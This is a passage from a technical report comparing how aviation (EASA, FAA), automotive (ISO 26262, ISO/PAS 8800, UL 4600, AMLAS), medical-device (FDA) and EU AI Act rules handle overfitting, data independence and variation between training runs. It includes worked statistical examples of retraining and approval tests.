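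### From guidance to rules

In November 2025, EASA took the first step towards formal rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which respond to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, as the concept paper does, and includes AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal would apply this general framework to the individual areas of aviation. According to an EASA rulemaking document, the texts concerned include regulations on aircrew, air traffic management and aerodromes, and all related certification specifications.

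In June 2026, EASA also published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. It adds Level 3, advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent during the operation (EASA, 2026). It also adds symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning results can depend heavily on the random seed, so this extension makes the objective on the stability of learning algorithms more important.

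| Document | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 (March 2024) | Machine learning, Levels 1 and 2 | Guidance, not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Data-driven AI, Levels 1 and 2 | Proposed rules, not binding; opened for three months of public comment |
| Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Draft guidance; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |

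The proposed rules thus keep the levels of Issue 2 but change its legal form. Proposed Issue 03 has the same legal form as Issue 2 but a wider scope. EASA's announcements describe both texts in general terms and leave open whether the objective on generalisation bounds will keep its present wording. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the NPA, and the second proposal was still to come.

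### The industry standard, the FAA and the first approvals

Aviation rules usually leave detailed methods to industry standards, such as DO-178C for ordinary software. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have a joint working group on a planned standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The group was still working on it when EASA published Issue 2 in March 2024, and EASA expected to refine its own methods in line with the result. Without a standard that authorities recognise, each company has to agree its methods with the authority for each project.

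The FAA has taken a less prescriptive approach. Much of its published work is research with industry, not policy, such as the reports by Redman and colleagues and by Balduzzi and colleagues. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles rather than objectives for a training run. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is low, and distinguishes models that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning. An American applicant still has to show that the equipment performs its intended function under all foreseeable conditions, but the roadmap gives no method for doing so with a trained network.

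Europe may have been close to a first approval. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports a forecast by EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, that an AI-based system for detecting other aircraft could be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. In September 2026, Ryan reported on demonstrations in Cologne of AI systems for the cockpit, but a demonstration doesn't require the evidence that an approval does.

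## What do the rules for road vehicles and medical devices require?

EASA asks applicants to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm. The rules for cars and medical devices deal with repeated training less directly, mostly by requiring developers to retest a model after they change it. Retesting protects users from a bad retrained model only if the test can detect that the model is bad.

### Hazards without a fault

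ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics or software malfunction. But a network that overlooks a pedestrian in low sun may be working exactly as built. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this second kind of hazard under the term "functional insufficiencies". ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to machine learning.

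ISO 21448 lets developers choose their own acceptance criterion for risk, such as being at least as safe as the system the new one replaces, and they turn it into targets they can test. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes 3 million kilometres without an event. A hundred test cars averaging 50 kilometres an hour would need 600 hours each. That is feasible once, but the count starts again whenever the model is retrained.

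Under ISO 26262, some models may need only ordinary quality control, labelled QM (quality management). The standard grades a hazard QM or from A to D, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chipmaker Qualcomm, consider a hands-off motorway driving system that mistakes a nearby road for the motorway and offers the function where it isn't safe. They rate this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 still requires them to assess the remaining risk, since people could be badly hurt and the driver might not react in time.

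They then give an example requirement for the network that recognises the road. At least 99% of its decisions must be right, with no more than one false decision in ten hours. If it decides five times a second, as another of their requirements suggests, it makes 180,000 decisions in ten hours, and a 1% error rate would mean 1,800 false ones. The limit of one false decision in ten hours is therefore far stricter than the 99% requirement. Two models trained from different seeds could both reach 99% while only one of them came close to meeting the stricter limit.

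ISO 21448 covers variation between training runs only by implication, because a run that produced a worse model would be one more source of "functional insufficiencies".

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, centres on the **safety case**, a structured argument with evidence that a product is acceptably safe. The argument must cover listed topics, including the training data, robustness to input variation, and changes in a model's behaviour after deployment. Developers set their own pass marks and defend them to an independent assessor. Retraining counts as a change after deployment, so the standard also covers variation between training runs, at least by implication.

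### Data and retraining under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 sets out principles for a safety argument that developers write for each project, so they have to justify their own limits on errors and on the generalisation gap. ISO explains in the introduction that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. In June 2026, ISO listed the document as due for revision.

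It is more specific about data. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), it lists nine properties that a data set should have, including completeness, representativeness and independence. Independence means that no information leaks between the data sets. The paper gives two common violations: putting consecutive video frames into different sets, and taking all the data from the same streets in the same weather and traffic. Independence goes further than EASA's rule that the sets must share no data point.

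Practice lags behind these requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues checked the documentation of four well-known collections of real driving data and found partial evidence of independence in one and none in the other three. Their advice on overfitting is inconsistent. They recommend stratified random sampling to avoid overlap, but sampling individual frames this way causes the leakage that the paper warns about.

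One of the paper's example requirements is that the training and validation sets contain at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A program can check this easily, and the example test correctly rejects a set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated. But a camera that takes ten frames a second produces 10,000 images in about 17 minutes, so a single drive could meet the requirement. Developers also need to state a minimum number of independent drives.

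ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause titled "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment", and Abbaspour and colleagues (2026) report that any system modified after deployment needs approval again before it returns to service.

The standard implies run-to-run variation without stating it directly. The closest wording is a principle called "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which Abbaspour and colleagues (2025) attribute to the standard. In their account, developers document how the small batches used in training affect the system's predictability. They also warn that retraining "can unpredictably impact previously verified properties", but don't attribute this to the standard. An annex in ISO's August 2024 draft lists measures for safer training, including tuning, data augmentation and confidence calibration, but has no heading for seeds or repeated runs.

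Some of the recommended tests would reveal the variation anyway. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that estimates the charge left in a car battery. Its list of suitable methods includes cross-validation, the same idea as the k-fold sampling that EASA suggests. Developers who report the spread of the cross-validation results as well as the average get evidence about the training recipe with little extra work.

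Their design also limits how much depends on any one training run. In this arrangement, called a safety cage, a simple monitor without machine learning checks the battery's voltage and temperature and blocks the network's output if it could lead to dangerous overheating. Retraining the network doesn't change the monitor, so tests of the monitor remain valid. However, Skoglund and colleagues point out that unless the monitor can catch every way the network can fail, some of the safety requirements still fall on the network. A cage is easier to build for a battery, which has measurable safe limits, than for a camera system, where no simple rule can detect that a pedestrian is missing from the output.

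### How AMLAS builds an argument

ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a safety argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to build one, developed at the University of York, that combines reusable argument patterns with a process for producing the evidence. The patterns are diagrams that break a claim such as "the network meets its safety requirements" into smaller claims, until each rests on a document or test result. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, describes the process as six stages that yield 34 pieces of evidence.

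*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) sets out safety requirements for detecting stop signs. The table applies the six stages to this example.

| Stage | What developers have to show |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | How the car's safety depends on the network, such as how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles |
| 2. Requirements | That it is enough to detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position |
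| 3. Data | That the pictures cover the ODD and the data sets are suitable for their purposes |
| 4. Learning | That the trained network meets the requirements in the developers' own tests |
| 5. Verification | That it also meets them on pictures the developers have never used |
| 6. Deployment | That it still meets them on the car's hardware, as part of the whole system |

Overfitting comes up in stages 3 to 5. AMLAS divides the pictures into development data, internal test data and verification data. Suppose the network detects signs in 99% of the development frames but only 91% of the internal test frames. The developers recognise overfitting, collect more varied pictures and retrain until the internal figure reaches 96%. That figure is somewhat optimistic because they have used the internal test data repeatedly. A separate team then measures 93% on the verification data, and the network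 fails the requirement.

This procedure is sound, but it can only check the requirement as written. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, so a camera that takes ten frames a second would see the sign in about 58 of them. A network that missed two or three of those frames would score about 95% and do no harm. But a network that misses one sign in 20 completely, and detects all the others in every frame, also scores about 95%. Changing the training seed could produce the dangerous kind of network instead of the harmless kind, and both would pass. The developers therefore need a separate limit on the share of signs that the network misses completely.

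Hawkins starts from a limit on missed signs and derives a figure per frame using assumptions about speed, braking and how many detections the car needs. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that developers have already done this kind of work, translating the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for each component. According to the paper, this hasn't happened for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves under limited conditions and ask the driver to take over when necessary. Measuring a model's error rate more precisely doesn't settle whether to approve it if nobody knows which error rate is safe.

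AMLAS covers run-to-run variation only by implication, if at all. Hawkins and colleagues say the evidence should justify "the acceptable safety of these components", which refers to the finished network and not to the other networks that the same training recipe could have produced. Developers could still include a record of repeated runs as evidence in stage 4.

### What the FDA expects of medical devices

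The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicitly mentions overfitting in the ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices that it published with the Canadian and British regulators in October 2021. Under one principle, training and test data must be independent, and developers should consider every source of dependence, "including patient, data acquisition, and site factors". A developer who followed this principle would avoid the mixed brain scans and hospital shortcuts described earlier. Under another, developers who retrain a device already in use should have controls on the "risks of overfitting, unintended bias, or degradation of the model". The International Medical Device Regulators Forum published its own version of the principles in January 2025.

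The same month, the FDA issued draft guidance on what an application for an AI-enabled device should contain. Applicants would describe where the data came from, how they trained and tuned the model, and how they kept the test data separate. They would also report performance for patient subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and across clinical sites and types of equipment. The draft is only a proposal, and even final FDA guidance is a recommendation, so manufacturers may use another method if it satisfies the law.

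For retraining, the most important document is the FDA's guidance on **predetermined change control plans**, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has allowed the manufacturer to have a plan for certain changes approved along with the device, and then to make those changes without a new application as long as it follows the plan.

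Such a plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. If a new model fails its evaluation, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the model.

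The guidance addresses run-to-run variation implicitly, through the evaluation of each change and its section on "re-training practices". It doesn't set a number of training runs, so the manufacturer has to decide how the plan handles them.

### A retraining plan for a model that comes out different

Suppose an approved device looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and the manufacturer plans to retrain it every year with new images. The sealed test set contains 1,000 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, each from a different patient. The approved model misses 80 of them. The retrained model finds 40 of those 80 but misses 35 that the approved model found, so it misses 75 in total.

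The new model is better by 0.5 percentage points. Since the two models differ on 75 patients, the standard error of that difference is about √75/1000, or 0.87 points. With 95% confidence, the new model is at most 0.9 points worse than the old one. If the plan allows a loss of up to 2 points, the new model passes. The plan would need a similar limit for false alarms on healthy patients.

The average does not show the 35 patients whose collapsed lungs only the old model would have found. The plan should require a doctor to review these cases before release, and it should state which findings would block the update. If 20 of the 35 X-rays came from the same type of scanner, for instance, retraining has probably created a new weakness.

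Each subgroup needs its own limit and enough patients to test it. If 100 of the 1,000 patients belong to a certain age group and the models disagree on 7.5% of them, as they do overall, the standard error is 2.7 points. Even if both models miss the same number of patients in this group, the manufacturer can only rule out a loss of more than 4.5 points. To rule out a loss of 2 points, it would need at least 500 patients with a collapsed lung from that age group.

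The plan also has to specify what happens after a failure. If the manufacturer can keep changing the seed until a model passes, the test loses much of its value. If an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing and the results of ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Testing every attempt on the same patients makes the results less independent and lowers that chance, but it remains above 5%. The plan should fix the number of training runs in advance, allow only the run chosen on validation data into the sealed test, and limit how often the developers can use that test set before replacing it.

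Lastly, the plan has to name the model that each update will be compared with. If each update may be 2 points worse than the one before, five updates could reduce performance by 10 points without breaking the rule. Comparing every new model with the one the FDA originally reviewed prevents this decline.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Unlike the standards and guidance above, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is law. It requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies". The article lists technical redundancy as one way to achieve this, though networks that differ only in their random seeds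 would be a weak form of redundancy.

The Act sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't mention repeated training in this article, but the word "consistently" implicitly covers variation between training runs. The word could be read narrowly, to mean only that a given model must keep working well as conditions change. But providers often retrain a model during its lifecycle, so it makes sense to apply the requirement to successive versions too. The duty to declare accuracy supports this broader reading, since a figure measured on one version may be wrong for the next.

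Article 10 also requires training, validation and test sets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It doesn't specify how to split the data.

The Act also has a counterpart to the FDA's plans. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which providers show that a system meets the requirements, but changes that the provider planned for in the first assessment don't count as substantial. A provider relying on this exception for retraining would be wise to specify the recipe, the tests and the limits in as much detail as for the FDA.

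European standards are supposed to turn these general terms into methods that developers can follow. If the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing one on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, as part of a larger set. The work fell behind schedule, and in October 2025 the two bodies adopted special measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

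The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk requirements. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and set two new dates. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, have to comply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. AI in products that already need approval under EU safety law has to comply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

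Many medical devices belong to the second group, though in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to a part of the Act where Article 15 wouldn't apply to them directly. Cars and aircraft are already in that part, where the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under existing vehicle and aviation laws.
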